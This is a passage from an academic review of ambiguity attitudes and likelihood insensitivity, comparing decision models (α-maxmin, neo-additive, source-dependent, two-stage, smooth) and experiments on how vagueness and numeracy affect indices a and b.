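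In this model, two jumps flatten the response. An event's weight jumps from 0 to 0.16 when it goes from impossible to barely possible, and from 0.76 to 1 when it goes from almost certain to certain. This leaves only 0.60 of the scale for all the differences in between. The working paper of the same title, Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2003), links the jumps to familiar behaviour. A poor person may buy a lottery ticket at unfair odds because it gives them a chance of becoming rich when they would otherwise be certain to stay poor. A rich person may demand a very high return before accepting even a small chance of losing a fortune.

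The working paper also shows that the function is mathematically equivalent to the set-of-probabilities model above, with *e* = *f* + *h* and *k* = *f*/(*f* + *h*). Bets on the stock index therefore can't distinguish the two models. A person who weighs a range from 20% to 60% and a person who has a firm belief of 1/3 but also feels hope and fear will fill in the choice lists identically. Anantanasuwong and colleagues attribute the hope-and-fear interpretation to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Craig Fox, who in 1995 described insensitivity as a sign of hope about long shots and fear of losing near-certainties.

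The neo-additive function can still be tested. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, *a* and *b* are the same however researchers divide the possibilities into events if and only if the function is neo-additive. If it is, a researcher who divides tomorrow's temperature into three bands, and then into three different bands, should find the same *a* both times, apart from noise.

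When there are more than two outcomes, people may well have attitudes toward the middling ones, but the model is too simple to represent them. Suppose an investment pays €0, €50 or €100 with equal probability. For the test-case person, adding €15 to the middle payoff is worth 0.6 × 1/3 × €15 = €3. Adding €15 to the top payoff is worth €5.40, because the top payoff also gets the extra weight of 0.16.

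The parameters *h* and *f* are weights, and neither specifically represents numeracy. A person who starts at fifty-fifty and moves only 40% of the way toward the right figure, like the person with poor skills in the first section, has *h* = *f* = 0.3. The cognitive-noise model, in which people who doubt their own answers lean toward a default, can produce the same line. The neo-additive function is best seen as an accurate summary of a response that several causes could produce.

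### Weighting that depends on the source

Both models have trouble fitting the evidence if we assume pessimism is a fixed trait. Tversky and Fox found that basketball fans avoided ambiguity in bets on Ellsberg's urns but sought it in bets on basketball games (described in *Source Theory*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2025). In the set-of-probabilities model, *b* is (2*k* − 1)*e* and *e* can't be negative, so a change in how vague the odds seem can change the size of *b* but not its sign. To fit the fans' choices, the model needs a different *k* for basketball than for urns.

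Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues made this kind of dependence the starting point of their source method in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2011). A person has an ordinary probability *p* for each event, and these probabilities add up to 100%. They then convert *p* into a decision weight with the function wₛ from the previous section, which differs from one source of uncertainty to another. Solving wₛ(*p*) = w(*m*) for the matching probability gives

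*m* = w⁻¹(wₛ(*p*))

In this type of model, decision weights respond too weakly to changes in likelihood. *Source Theory* interprets a weight as the share of attention a person gives an event, and insensitivity as giving too much attention to the best and worst events and too little to those in between.

The stock-index experiment from the previous section illustrates this. On average, students valued a bet that the index would fall by more than 0.2% the same as 39 chances in 100, and a bet that it would fall by any amount or rise by less than 0.2% the same as 65 chances in 100. Adding the middle outcome therefore raised the bet's value by only 26 chances. Baillon and colleagues argue that people would value a bet on the middle outcome alone more highly than that, because it is then the best event and gets extra attention. The test-case person behaves this way, valuing a 1/3 event at 20 points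 when it is added to another bet but at 36 when it is alone.

Under the source method, people can misjudge known chances too, which helps show what effect numeracy could have. Suppose the weighting functions for known chances and for the stock index are both straight lines away from the extremes, with slopes of 0.8 and 0.48. A ten-point increase in the probability of an index event then adds 4.8 points of weight, as much as a six-point increase in a known chance. So *a* is one minus the ratio of the slopes, 1 − 0.48/0.8 = 0.40.

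A less numerate person might have slopes of 0.6 for known chances and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. They respond less to both kinds of chance, but the ratio is the same and so is *a*. If the slopes are 0.6 and 0.30, *a* rises to 0.50, because low skill reduces the slope for ambiguous bets by a larger proportion. The comparison with known chances removes the effect of low skill only when both slopes fall by the same proportion. If low skill takes 0.2 off both original slopes, leaving 0.6 and 0.28, *a* is 0.53. Numeracy could then be linked to *a* even though low skill reduces both slopes by the same amount.

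*Source Theory*, which gives the source method a formal foundation, is unusual in explicitly allowing for skill. Baillon and colleagues treat insensitivity as depending on both how vague the information is and the person's cognitive ability. Their definition doesn't separate the two contributions to a given value of *a*, so separating them requires experiments.

The theory implies that investors who find foreign shares harder to judge should prefer the foreign market when betting on unlikely gains. Their weighting of foreign events should be flatter, and flat weighting makes unlikely gains look attractive. Investors tend to prefer shares from their own country, which economists usually attribute to a dislike of the unfamiliar. Baillon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implication contradicts current thinking and leave the test to future work.

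Henkel points out that clearer odds should reduce likelihood insensitivity much less if it reflects a preference among sources than if it reflects vague beliefs. That prediction is hard to test, though, because a defender of source-dependent weighting can always say that the stock market effectively becomes a different source once people know more about it.

### Unreduced two-stage lotteries

Uzi Segal suggested in 1987 that people may behave as Ellsberg described without having any special attitude toward unknown probabilities. To someone who doesn't know what is in an urn, a bet on it resembles a compound lottery, in which chance first determines the contents and then a ball is drawn. A person who combined the two stages correctly would treat the bet like one with known probabilities, but Segal proposed that people don't combine them.

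An urn holds balls of three colours. A person thinks that one colour makes up 70% of the balls and the other two 15% each, and that each colour is equally likely to be the common one. For this person, a bet on red has a 1/3 chance of having a 70% probability of winning and a 2/3 chance of having a 15% probability. The overall probability of winning is 1/3 × 70% + 2/3 × 15% = 33.3%.

Suppose the person weights a known chance of *p* as 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so they are insensitive to known chances as well, and that their utility rises in proportion to the money. They work through the bet one stage at a time:

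1. They value each possible urn separately. A 15% chance is worth 0.29 of the prize and a 70% chance is worth 0.62.
2. They treat these two values as the prizes in the first stage. They are sure of at least 0.29 and have a 1/3 chance of 0.62. They weight that 1/3 chance as 0.40.
3. The bet is therefore worth 0.29 + 0.40 × (0.62 − 0.29) = 0.422 of the prize.

A known chance of 37% is worth the same, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.422, so the matching probability for red is 37% instead of 33.3%. A bet on red or black, which has a 1/3 chance of being a 30% bet and a 2/3 chance of being an 85% bet, has a matching probability of 63% instead of 66.7%. These two matching probabilities give an *a* of 0.22 and a *b* of zero. A slightly more pessimistic person, who weights known chances as 0.15 + 0.6*p*, has the same *a* but a *b* of 0.055, and so prefers Ellsberg's known urn.

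The flattening comes from the first stage. The person distorts the second stage and a known chance in the same way, so those distortions cancel when the person compares the two. The first-stage distortion remains because a known chance has no first stage.

In both examples *a* is the gap between the possible chances (0.55) multiplied by the person's insensitivity to known chances (0.4). A person who weights known chances accurately should therefore show no insensitivity to ambiguity, and people who are more insensitive to known chances should have a higher *a*. Anantanasuwong and colleagues found only weak support for this among investors. A rise of 1 in insensitivity to known chances, from perfect sensitivity to none, went with a rise of just 0.087 in *a*. They estimated insensitivity to known chances from only four questions per person, and error in that estimate would make the relationship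 look weaker than it is. With an alternative measure they found no clear relationship.

Numeracy has its clearest role in Segal's account. Combining the stages takes two multiplications and an addition, much like the arithmetic in a numeracy test, and a person who does it correctly has an *a* and a *b* of zero. If this explanation is right, people who misjudge ambiguous bets should also misjudge compound lotteries whose odds are all stated. But a person who bets on the stock index may have no idea how likely each possible probability is, and so cannot do the calculation. Economists have fitted a two-stage model to insurance choices, where the researchers supply the numbers.

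### The smooth model

The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, also has two stages, but people in it value known chances accurately. They have a probability for each possible chance *q* of winning. Before averaging over these chances, they pass each one through a function φ:

φ(*m*) = average of φ(*q*) over the possible chances

If φ is a straight line, *m* is the ordinary average and the person is neutral toward ambiguity. If φ bends downward, like a square root, the chance that an urn is very bad lowers *m* more than the chance that it is very good raises it, so the person is averse to ambiguity.

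With the three-colour urn and a square root for φ, the matching probability is 28.8% for red and 63.6% for red or black. The person is averse to ambiguity (*b* is 0.08) but slightly too sensitive to likelihood (*a* is −0.04). Two features of the model explain why it doesn't produce insensitivity. First, the average of several probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so the person's average chances for the three colours add up to 100% and cancel in the indices. In the set-of-probabilities model, the ranges for three equally likely events are each centred on 40%, so their centres add up to 120%. Second, a bet on red is exactly as uncertain as a bet against it. Baillon and colleagues show in *Belief hedges* that if aversion is the same at every level of utility, the discount is roughly the same for both bets, and *a* is close to zero.

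The model can produce insensitivity if φ bends upward for low values and downward for high ones, so that the person seeks ambiguity when the event is unlikely and avoids it when the event is likely. But φ applies to the value of a prospect, not its probability. Suppose someone's utility is proportional to money, and their φ switches from bending upward to bending downward at a value of €10. This person switches from seeking to avoiding ambiguity at a chance of about 50% when the prize is €20, and at about 25% when it is €40. In *Source Theory*, Baillon and colleagues count this against the model because they think attitudes to ambiguity depend mainly on the event. They cite a 2017 experiment by Chew and colleagues in which models based on that view fitted the data better.

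The smooth model doesn't explicitly include numeracy, but numeracy could affect estimates of φ without researchers noticing. A person who can't combine the two stages and pessimistically puts extra weight on the bad urn gives the same answers as a skilled person who dislikes not knowing which urn they face. Researchers who fit φ to those answers would conclude that both people prefer known odds.

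### Telling perception from attitude

Suppose the test-case person reads about the stock market for a month, and their *b* falls from 0.08 to 0.04. In the set-of-probabilities model, the odds could seem clearer to them, with *e* falling from 0.4 to 0.2, or they could have become less pessimistic, with *k* falling from 0.6 to 0.55. Index *a* would distinguish the two explanations, since it halves in the first case and stays at 0.40 in the second.

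That answer holds only if the model is right. If a person's *f* and *h* both halve in the neo-additive model, the cause might be clearer odds or weaker hopes and fears. Baillon and colleagues left both readings open when they introduced index *a* in 2018, describing it as a measure of "insensitivity/perception". *Belief hedges* shows that in the smooth model *b* is roughly the variance of the possible chances multiplied by the strength of aversion. A *b* of 0.08 could therefore reflect a variance of 0.04 and an aversion of 2, or a variance of 0.02 and an aversion of 4. Index *a* cannot distinguish these cases because it is near zero in both.

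One solution is to use different bets. Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, offers people three options. One wins with a 70% chance if it rains tomorrow, another wins with a 30% chance if it doesn't, and the third wins with a 21% chance whatever the weather. Someone who puts the chance of rain at exactly 30% finds all three equally good, and someone with any other single probability prefers one of the weather bets. But a person who thinks the chance is between 20% and 40%, and considers only the worst case, values the bet on rain at 14% and the bet against it at 18%, so they choose the fixed 21% chance. By changing the odds, a researcher can find where this preference begins and ends, which gives the limits of the person's range.

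The method works for people who consider only the worst case and, with some extra assumptions, for people who fit the smooth model. Schmidt notes that it doesn't extend to the α-maxmin model. In that model, the person with the 20% to 40% range and a *k* of 0.6 chooses the sure option only when the odds imply a chance between 28% and 32%. The width of that interval is *b*, not *e*. With a *k* of 0.5, they would never strictly prefer the sure option, however vague their beliefs. Mixing bets therefore fail for the model that best fits the American survey.

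*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) shows that the same difficulty arises when people's weighting of ambiguous events depends on how well off they are, and that a full separation requires further assumptions about behaviour.

*Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* sets out, for the smooth model, which choices would be enough. The main requirement is that the outcome reveals which theory of the world was correct. Suppose a family isn't sure whether building upstream has changed the river, and a survey at the end of the year will settle it. A researcher can then offer bets that depend on both the survey and the flood:

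- **Moving lottery tickets between "flood" and "no flood", if the river has changed.** The exchange rate that leaves the family indifferent, in either direction, gives the relative probabilities of the two outcomes under that theory.
- **Moving tickets between "river changed" and "river unchanged".** The family now cares about the spread between theories, so no single exchange rate leaves them indifferent in both directions. The compensation they require gives the weight they put on each theory and the shape of φ.

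Repeating these measurements when the family is better or worse off would show which component had changed. The approach requires bets on the theories themselves, and it needs at least three theories to characterise the standard smooth model. The six bets on a stock index cannot be used this way, because a rise or fall in the index does not reveal which theory of the market was right. In practice, researchers who want to separate perception from attitude have to measure perception directly, as Henkel did by asking people for their probability ranges, or change it by experiment.

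### What each model predicts

The predictions below assume that a person's underlying attitude stays fixed, whether the model represents it by *k*, by a weighting function or by φ.

| Model | The odds become clearer | Numeracy is higher | The source changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of probabilities | *a* falls, and *b* moves toward zero in the same proportion | No built-in effect; *a* and *b* change only if skill widens or narrows the range | *a* follows the vagueness of the source; *b* changes in proportion and keeps its sign |
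| Neo-additive weights | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Source-dependent weighting | *a* falls if vagueness causes the flat weights; little change if a preference among sources does | *a* falls if skill improves responses to ambiguous chances proportionally more than to known ones; no clear effect on *b* | *a* and *b* can both change, and *b* can change sign |
| Unreduced two-stage lottery | *a* and *b* move toward zero as the possible chances converge | *a* and *b* are zero for people who combine the stages correctly | *a* and *b* change with the gap between the possible chances |
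| Smooth model, constant aversion | *b* moves toward zero; *a* stays near zero | No built-in effect; *b* moves toward zero if φ partly reflects failure to combine the stages | *b* changes with the spread of the possible chances; *a* stays near zero |

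## Experiments that change how ambiguous an event is

If vague odds cause likelihood insensitivity, people should respond more weakly to likelihood when an event becomes harder to predict, and more strongly once they have learned about it. The set-of-probabilities model also implies that index *a* rises by as much as the range of probabilities a person considers. To test these predictions, researchers need to change how vague an event is while keeping the people, prize and choice lists the same.

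### Weather in four days and in eight weeks

Henkel used the weather because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Participants bet on how the average temperature in Bonn would change from one day to the next, four days ahead in half of the bets and eight weeks ahead in the other half. The 126 participants, nearly all students, spent about 40 minutes online and received €5, with the chance to win another €10.

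Each participant completed four parts, one for each combination of date (near or distant) and band for "no noticeable change" (wider or narrower). Each part contained the six choice lists needed for *a* and *b*. Impatience could also affect choices when the wait was longer, so the computer drew the known-chance lotteries when the weather settled the bets, and participants received any winnings on the same day whichever option they had chosen.

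The experiment also measured perceived ambiguity directly. Participants gave a best guess for each of the three single events, with the guesses adding up to 100%. They then used a slider to show how precise they thought each guess was. Each step widened the interval around the guess by one percentage point at each end, so someone who guessed 30% and moved ten steps away from "absolutely precise" reported a range of 20% to 40%. Perceived ambiguity is the average width of the three intervals, from 0 for a person with exact probabilities to 1 for a person who considers every probability possible.

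| Average | Four days ahead | Eight weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width (wide and narrow band alike) | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Index *a*, wide band | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Index *a*, narrow band | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Index *b*, wide band | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Index *b*, narrow band | −0.13 | −0.11 |

These figures come from the working paper of July 2023. The abstract of the article that Henkel published in 2024 states the same conclusions.

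Intervals widened by 0.18 on average, and *a* rose by 0.20 for the wide band and 0.16 for the narrow one, which is close to the one-for-one relationship in the set-of-probabilities model. As the model predicts, *a* rose most among people whose intervals widened most. When Henkel sorted people into four equal groups by how much their intervals had widened, *a* rose by 0.43 in the group with the largest increase and fell by 0.10 in the group whose intervals barely widened or shrank. The rank correlation between the change in interval width and the change in *a* was 0.49 for the wide band and 0.43 for the narrow one.

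People with wider intervals also tended to have a higher *a*. The correlation was 0.50 across all four parts. After correction for measurement error, it was 0.63 for the near date and 0.51 for the distant one.

The main analysis covers 113 of the 126 participants. Henkel dropped the nine with erratic answers and two who bet on the weather in every row, which leaves two exclusions unaccounted for. This matters little, because the results for all 126 are similar. In the full sample *a* rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and from 0.57 to 0.70, and the overall correlation was 0.45.

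### Where the results depart from the model

Although *a* changed by about as much as the intervals did, it exceeded their average width by about 0.2 in every part. Only 16% to 27% of people had an *a* within 0.1 of their own interval width. In a regression across all four parts, the predicted *a* for someone who reported no vagueness was still about 0.32. Either something other than reported vagueness flattens these people's responses, or they understate how vague the odds seem to them.

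The result for aversion also fits poorly with the set-of-probabilities model, in which *b* must grow in proportion to perceived ambiguity if a person's pessimism stays fixed. Henkel takes the stability of *b* as support for the view that perceived ambiguity and aversion are separate. But these participants sought ambiguity on average, so under the model more vagueness should have made them seek it more. For the wide band, *b* should have moved from −0.13 to about −0.19, but it moved only to −0.14. For the narrow band, it should have moved to about −0.17, but it moved in the wrong direction, to −0.11. The gaps are small compared with the differences between people, but they suggest that vagueness flattens responses without strengthening a person's liking or dislike of ambiguity. Source-dependent weighting can easily accommodate that, since it allows the slope to change while *b* stays the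 same.

A more basic problem with the intervals is that the slider extends them equally in both directions until they reach 0% or 100%, and in the set-of-probabilities model a symmetric range does not produce insensitivity. For example, if a participant's best guess is 33% and their interval is 27 percentage points wide, the slider records a range of roughly 20% to 47%, which is centred on the guess and so implies no pull toward 50%. The widths are therefore best read as a rough measure of how vague the odds seem, and the close match between the change in width and the change in *a* is a less precise confirmation than it looks.

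### Other effects of a distant date

Moving an event eight weeks away could raise *a* even if vagueness, in the model's sense, played no role. People might, for instance, take less care over a question they consider unanswerable, and random answers raise *a*. Participants would have had to answer an extra 37% of questions at random to raise *a* from 0.46 to 0.66 this way. That much guessing would also have shrunk *b* for the wide band from −0.13 to about −0.08, but *b* did not shrink. For the narrow band, *b* shrank to −0.11, about halfway to what guessing would produce, so the evidence against guessing is decent but not overwhelming.

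Weather forecasts could also explain part of the rise in *a*, by distorting the near-date figure. A participant who has read that a cold front will arrive in four days may regard a warmer day as nearly impossible, and near-impossible events push the measured *a* toward zero. Nobody has such a forecast eight weeks ahead. Participants' best guesses would show how often they saw an event as nearly impossible, but the working paper does not report this check.

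The order of the questions could matter too. Participants who have just told the experimenter that they are unsure might feel that they should bet accordingly. To test this, Henkel randomised whether the interval questions or the choice lists came first, and the results point the other way:

| Average *a* | Four days ahead | Eight weeks ahead | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice lists first, wide band | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
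| Choice lists first, narrow band | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Interval questions first, wide band | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Interval questions first, narrow band | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The distant date had about twice the effect on people who had not yet stated any probabilities as on people who had. None of the differences between the two orders is statistically significant at the 5% level (the smallest p-value is 0.08), so this may be chance. If the difference is real, it is directly relevant to numeracy, because the interval questions made people divide 100% among three events before they bet, and doing this arithmetic may have helped them respond to likelihood when they had little other information.

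### Where numeracy could still matter

Numeracy cannot have produced the average rise in *a*, because the same people answered both sets of questions within 40 minutes and their skill with probabilities did not change. This is the strongest reason to think that vagueness has an effect of its own.

The correlation of 0.50 across people is weaker evidence. Someone who finds probabilities difficult may report wide intervals because they doubt their own guesses, and may also fill in the choice lists too close to fifty-fifty. Low skill would then create the correlation even if neither answer affected the other. This is plausible because people were instructed to use the slider to indicate how accurate they thought their stated probabilities were. A person can doubt a guess because the weather is unpredictable or because they are bad at guessing, and the slider doesn't distinguish the two.

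The correlation between changes is harder to explain this way, because comparing each person with themselves removes fixed differences in skill. Skill could still determine how much vagueness increases a person's insensitivity. Without a forecast, a numerate participant might ask how often the temperature in Bonn changes by more than 1.8 degrees from one day to the next, and settle on a fairly narrow range. A less numerate participant who had relied on the forecast might have no other basis for an estimate. The intervals would then widen, and *a* would rise, mostly among the less numerate.

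Henkel did not measure numeracy. The regressions control for age, gender, final school grade and subject of study, and adding these controls left the effect of interval width unchanged at 0.70. Grades and subject of study are somewhat related to skill in probability, so this is weak evidence against numeracy as a hidden cause. But they are crude proxies, and students at one German university differ much less in numeracy than the general population does, so numeracy could not explain much of the variation in this sample.

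### How much of the variation vagueness explains

Because each person had four values of *a*, Henkel could break down the variation in *a* by adding terms to a regression one at a time. Interval width alone accounted for 24% of the variation. Letting each person have their own constant level of *a* added 39%. Letting the effect of width differ between people added another 16%, and 21% remained unexplained. For aversion, the corresponding figures were 0%, 66%, 20% and 14%.

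Henkel interprets the 39% as preference, but it could equally reflect numeracy, a habit of switching in the middle of a choice list, or any other trait that stayed constant for 40 minutes. The 24% also reflects more than vagueness. Width entered the regression first, so the 24% includes everything width shares with stable traits. For example, it includes any overlap that arises because less numerate people have both wider intervals and a higher *a*.

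Most of the 16% is probably an artefact rather than evidence that people differ in how strongly vagueness affects them, which is where a moderating effect of numeracy would show up. Giving each of 113 people their own slope adds 112 parameters to a regression with only 452 observations, and that many parameters will fit some of the noise. With noise of the size in these data, the expected gain is about 12 points even if width affects everyone equally. The individual constant levels also gain about 12 points from noise, which leaves roughly 27 of the 39 for real personal differences. By this estimate, noise makes up between 40% and 50% of the variation in *a*, close to the 47% that Anantanasuwong and colleagues found among investors.

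Real differences between people therefore seem to account for about as much of the variation as interval width does. Adding a numeracy test to this design could show how much of each share is due to numerical skill.

### Learning from share prices

An event can also become less vague when people learn more about it. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, had 64 finance students in Rotterdam trade options on companies that had just joined the New York Stock Exchange. A newly listed share has no price history, so the researchers could control how much the students knew about it. The students saw nothing about one share, the daily returns of the first week for another, and the returns of the first month for a third. The researchers hid the company names, and they used a different share each time so that students could not carry information over.

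Each option paid €20 if the share moved in a particular way on its 21st trading day, for example if it rose by more than 0.5%. Students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each option. Suppose a student asks €8 for the option on a rise, €7 for the option on little change, and €12 for an option that pays in either case. The two separate options are together worth €15 to the student, €3 more than the combined option, which covers the same outcomes. If the student is neither optimistic nor pessimistic and values money in proportion to its amount, this gap implies an insensitivity of 0.30.

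The median insensitivity was 0.32 with no information and 0.19 after a month of prices. A single week of prices made no clear difference to insensitivity. The only significant change in pessimism was a slight shift toward optimism in the one-week condition. Pessimism was also more stable within students, with a correlation of 0.68 between the no-information and one-month conditions, compared with 0.28 for insensitivity. This matches the pattern in the weather experiment, although the two groups of researchers changed the vagueness in opposite directions and used different kinds of event.

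The size of the effect depends on how one treats erratic answers. Baillon and colleagues excluded students who valued a combined option well below one of its parts or whose answers implied impossible probabilities, which left 54 students in the no-information condition and 46 in the one-month condition. In a statistical model that allows for random error, insensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.18 after a month when they excluded choices that violated monotonicity, and from 0.38 to about 0.30 when they included all choices. The smaller drop is significant only at the 10% level. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but the effect may be only about two-thirds as large as the medians suggest.

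Selling prices also measure something broader than index *a*, because they do not compare the bet with a known chance. A student who misjudges known probabilities will therefore look insensitive. The change between conditions is still informative, because seeing a month of share prices should not alter how someone treats a known 30% chance.

Even after a month, students were far from perfectly sensitive. The published version, *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes* (2018), concludes that behaviour moved toward the standard theory but that substantial deviations remained. Twenty daily returns are a small sample, and to use them, students had to count how many fell into each category and convert the counts into chances. Such information makes odds clearer only to people who can process it. Finance students presumably can, and the experiment included nobody who might struggle, so it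 cannot show whether less numerate people would have learned as much.

Information does not necessarily reduce insensitivity. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* examines theoretical learners who start with neo-additive weights and update them by one of three standard rules. Under all three, ambiguity grows as data accumulate. The students in Rotterdam did not behave like these learners, at least over the first month of trading.

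### Familiar and unfamiliar events

Researchers can't always control what people know, so several have compared events that people already find more or less familiar. Kilka and Weber (2001), in *What Determines the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function Under Uncertainty?*, separated a person's judgment of how likely an event is from the weight the person then gives that judgment. They let the weighting differ between sources of uncertainty and found that people who felt more competent about a source were more sensitive to likelihood.

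This fits the idea that vagueness makes people less sensitive to changes in likelihood, since people usually know more about subjects on which they feel competent. But felt competence is self-rated, so it has the same problems as self-rated numeracy, and it was not randomly assigned. People who feel competent about shares may be better at probability, more confident in general, or both.

The more recent *Testing Source Influence on Ambiguity Reaction* (Lotito, Maffioletti and Santoni, 2023) gives little support to the felt-knowledge explanation. The study randomly divided 133 students in Rome into three groups. One group bet on the number of new Covid-19 cases on a given day, another on the spread between government bond yields, and another on football results. Each group faced an Italian and a French version of its events. All the students also bet on an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that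 were yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. The prize was always €15.

| Median *a* | French events | Italian events | Urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases (42 people) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Bond spread (45 people) | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Football (46 people) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Students rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the Italian events in all three groups. For Covid-19, the median rating on a seven-point scale was 4 for Italy and 2 for France. If felt knowledge made people more sensitive, insensitivity (*a*) should have been clearly lower for Italy. The difference was not statistically significant for Covid-19 or the bond spread, and for football the regression showed *more* insensitivity for the Italian matches. Emotional involvement, which was also higher for the Italian events, may have offset any effect of knowledge, but the study found no clear effect of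 that either.

Lotito and colleagues also report that people were more insensitive to real-world events than to the urn, and less averse to them. Part of the difference in insensitivity comes from the urn's design. The chance of red is known to be one third and the chance of yellow or blue two thirds, so two of the six bets involve no ambiguity. Someone who values every ambiguous bet at 0.16 + 0.6*p* and treats the two known chances accurately would have an *a* of 0.27 for the urn instead of 0.40. Multiplying the urn medians by 1.5 to correct for this gives about 0.58 for the Covid-19 group, 0.23 for the bond group and 0.38 for the football group. After this correction, only the bond group is still clearly more insensitive to the real events than to the urn. The urn understates aversion (*b*) in the same way, so the students' greater dislike of the urn is, if anything, stronger than reported.

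In the Covid-19 group, students who found the experiment difficult had a significantly higher *a* than those who found it easy, after controls for age, gender, region and experience with experiments. This suggests that skill matters, but the group had only 42 members, the bond group showed no such pattern, and people can find a task difficult without being innumerate. Lotito and colleagues also did not measure how vague the odds seemed to each person, so the differences between sources could reflect vagueness, difficulty or taste.

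### Stated chances in simulated races

In all of these experiments, the researchers infer insensitivity from bets or prices and don't know the true probability of the event. Foster, Frijters and colleagues (2018) could find the true probability in *Expectation formation in an evolving game of uncertainty*. At a university in Sydney, 239 participants watched animated races between five cars and bet on one. The race paused after the third, sixth and ninth of its ten laps. At each pause, participants estimated how often their car would win if the race continued 1,000 times from that point. The researchers then ran the continuations on a computer to find the real chance.

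Participants also answered "How confident are you that your guess is roughly right?" on a scale up to 100%. Foster and colleagues measured ambiguity as the shortfall from 100%, which averaged 0.29.

In the simplest regression, people's estimates rose only about five points for every ten-point rise in the true chance. They rose even less among people who felt unsure. With the full set of controls, the same ten-point rise went with an increase of 5.7 points when someone was completely confident, about 3.5 points at the average level of ambiguity, and about 1.9 points when confidence was 50%.

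Because these are estimates rather than choices, they show something index *a* can't, which is that at least some of the flatness arises when people judge how likely an event is, before any attitude toward betting on the unknown comes into play. The researchers did not pay for accurate estimates, but participants who gave their car a lower chance were more likely to withdraw and recover part of their stake, even after accounting for the true chance.

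Some participants, though, put the chance of winning at about 20%, with high confidence, when their car was almost certain to win. If confidence measures perceived ambiguity, a person can perceive little ambiguity and still be badly wrong about the odds. With experience, estimates improved only slightly, following the true chances a little more closely in the last three races than in the first three, and their scatter did not shrink. Reported ambiguity fell from 0.32 at the first pause of the first race to 0.23 at the last pause of the last race.

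Confidence was not randomly assigned in this experiment, so differences in skill could explain the link between ambiguity and flat estimates. A participant who can't work out what a two-car lead with three laps to go is worth will probably be unsure and give an answer that barely reacts to the lead. Foster and colleagues had a partial measure of skill, because participants earned their stake by adding up digits for ten minutes. People who earned more gave less scattered estimates, which suggests that low skill or low effort goes with noisier answers. But the regressions tested only whether earnings shifted the estimates up or down and how much they reduced the scatter. They did not test whether people who were better at arithmetic responded more strongly to the true chance, as the numeracy explanation predicts.

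## Experiments that separate numerical skill from ambiguity attitude

If low numeracy makes people less sensitive to how likely ambiguous events are, it should also affect their choices when the probabilities are known. Someone who has trouble using a stated probability of 30% is unlikely to do better when no probability is given.

### Numeracy and known probabilities

Suppose a person can take €30 for certain or a 50% chance of €80. The gamble has the higher expected value, €40. Across many kinds of task, people with higher numeracy scores choose the option with the higher expected value more often, although even they seldom seem to calculate it. The difference is largest in problems like this one, where the gamble is worth more on average. When the sure amount is worth more, less numerate people do about as well, because they tend to choose the sure amount anyway. A person may therefore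 choose the option with the higher expected value more often because of a willingness to gamble as well as numerical skill.

Less numerate people also have more distorted probability weighting, meaning the weights implied by their choices are further from the stated chances. The numeracy explanation of likelihood insensitivity requires this, but it also requires low numeracy to flatten responses to ambiguous events proportionally more than responses to stated chances.

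Greater numerical skill does not always bring people's choices closer to what standard decision theory recommends. Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024), in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, asked 2,813 American adults to imagine two deals on the federal debt limit that would affect 6 million jobs. Half read that Deal A would preserve 2 million jobs, while Deal B had a one-third chance of preserving all 6 million and a two-thirds chance of preserving none. The other half read the same deals described as losses, with Deal A certain to lose 4 million jobs and Deal B having a one-third chance of losing none and a two-thirds chance of losing all 6 million.

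The wording, which should not matter, affected numerate people's choices more than those of less numerate people. Numerate people's predicted probability of choosing the certain deal was 72% when the question described jobs preserved and 37% when it described jobs lost, a difference of 35 points. For less numerate people the figures were 63% and 44%, a difference of 19 points. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers only split people into two groups at the middle score of an 11-question test, but the gap between the groups remained after they controlled for education, income and political knowledge.

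A likely reason is that numerate people get more out of numbers, including feelings about them. Fitz and colleagues describe earlier work by Peters and colleagues, which found that numerate people were more likely than others to rate inferior bets as attractive and had clearer feelings about their chances of winning. Numeracy may therefore make people more responsive to a stated chance without making their choices more consistent.

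### Answers of "fifty-fifty"

When a survey asks for a probability, a surprising number of people answer 50%, and often they don't mean it as a number. In think-aloud interviews, many people used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty about how to answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People were more likely to say that they had no idea, or that no one could know, when they had answered 50% than when they had given another answer.

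Less numerate people give 50% as an answer more often. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked 5,366 Dutch adults 18 probability questions, mostly about health, such as the chance of catching flu with and without a flu shot. With answers rounded to whole numbers, people with below-median numeracy scores gave 50% as their answer to about 11% of the questions, compared with 7% for the rest.

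The habit partly depends on how the survey collects answers. The researchers randomly assigned people to type a number or to click on a line running from 0% to 100%, and some of those given the line could magnify the part they had clicked. Among people who typed, the less numerate answered 0%, 50% or 100% about eight percentage points more often than the numerate did. With either version of the line, the gap was only a point or two. Answers given on the line predicted people's health and behaviour at least as well as typed ones, so the line did not just replace "fifty-fifty" with random clicks.

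The habit of answering fifty-fifty when unsure could raise index *a* specifically. A person who has no idea how likely a share price is to rise can fall back on fifty-fifty, but nobody needs to do so for a lottery with a stated 30% chance. Low numeracy would then flatten responses to unknown odds without affecting responses to known odds.

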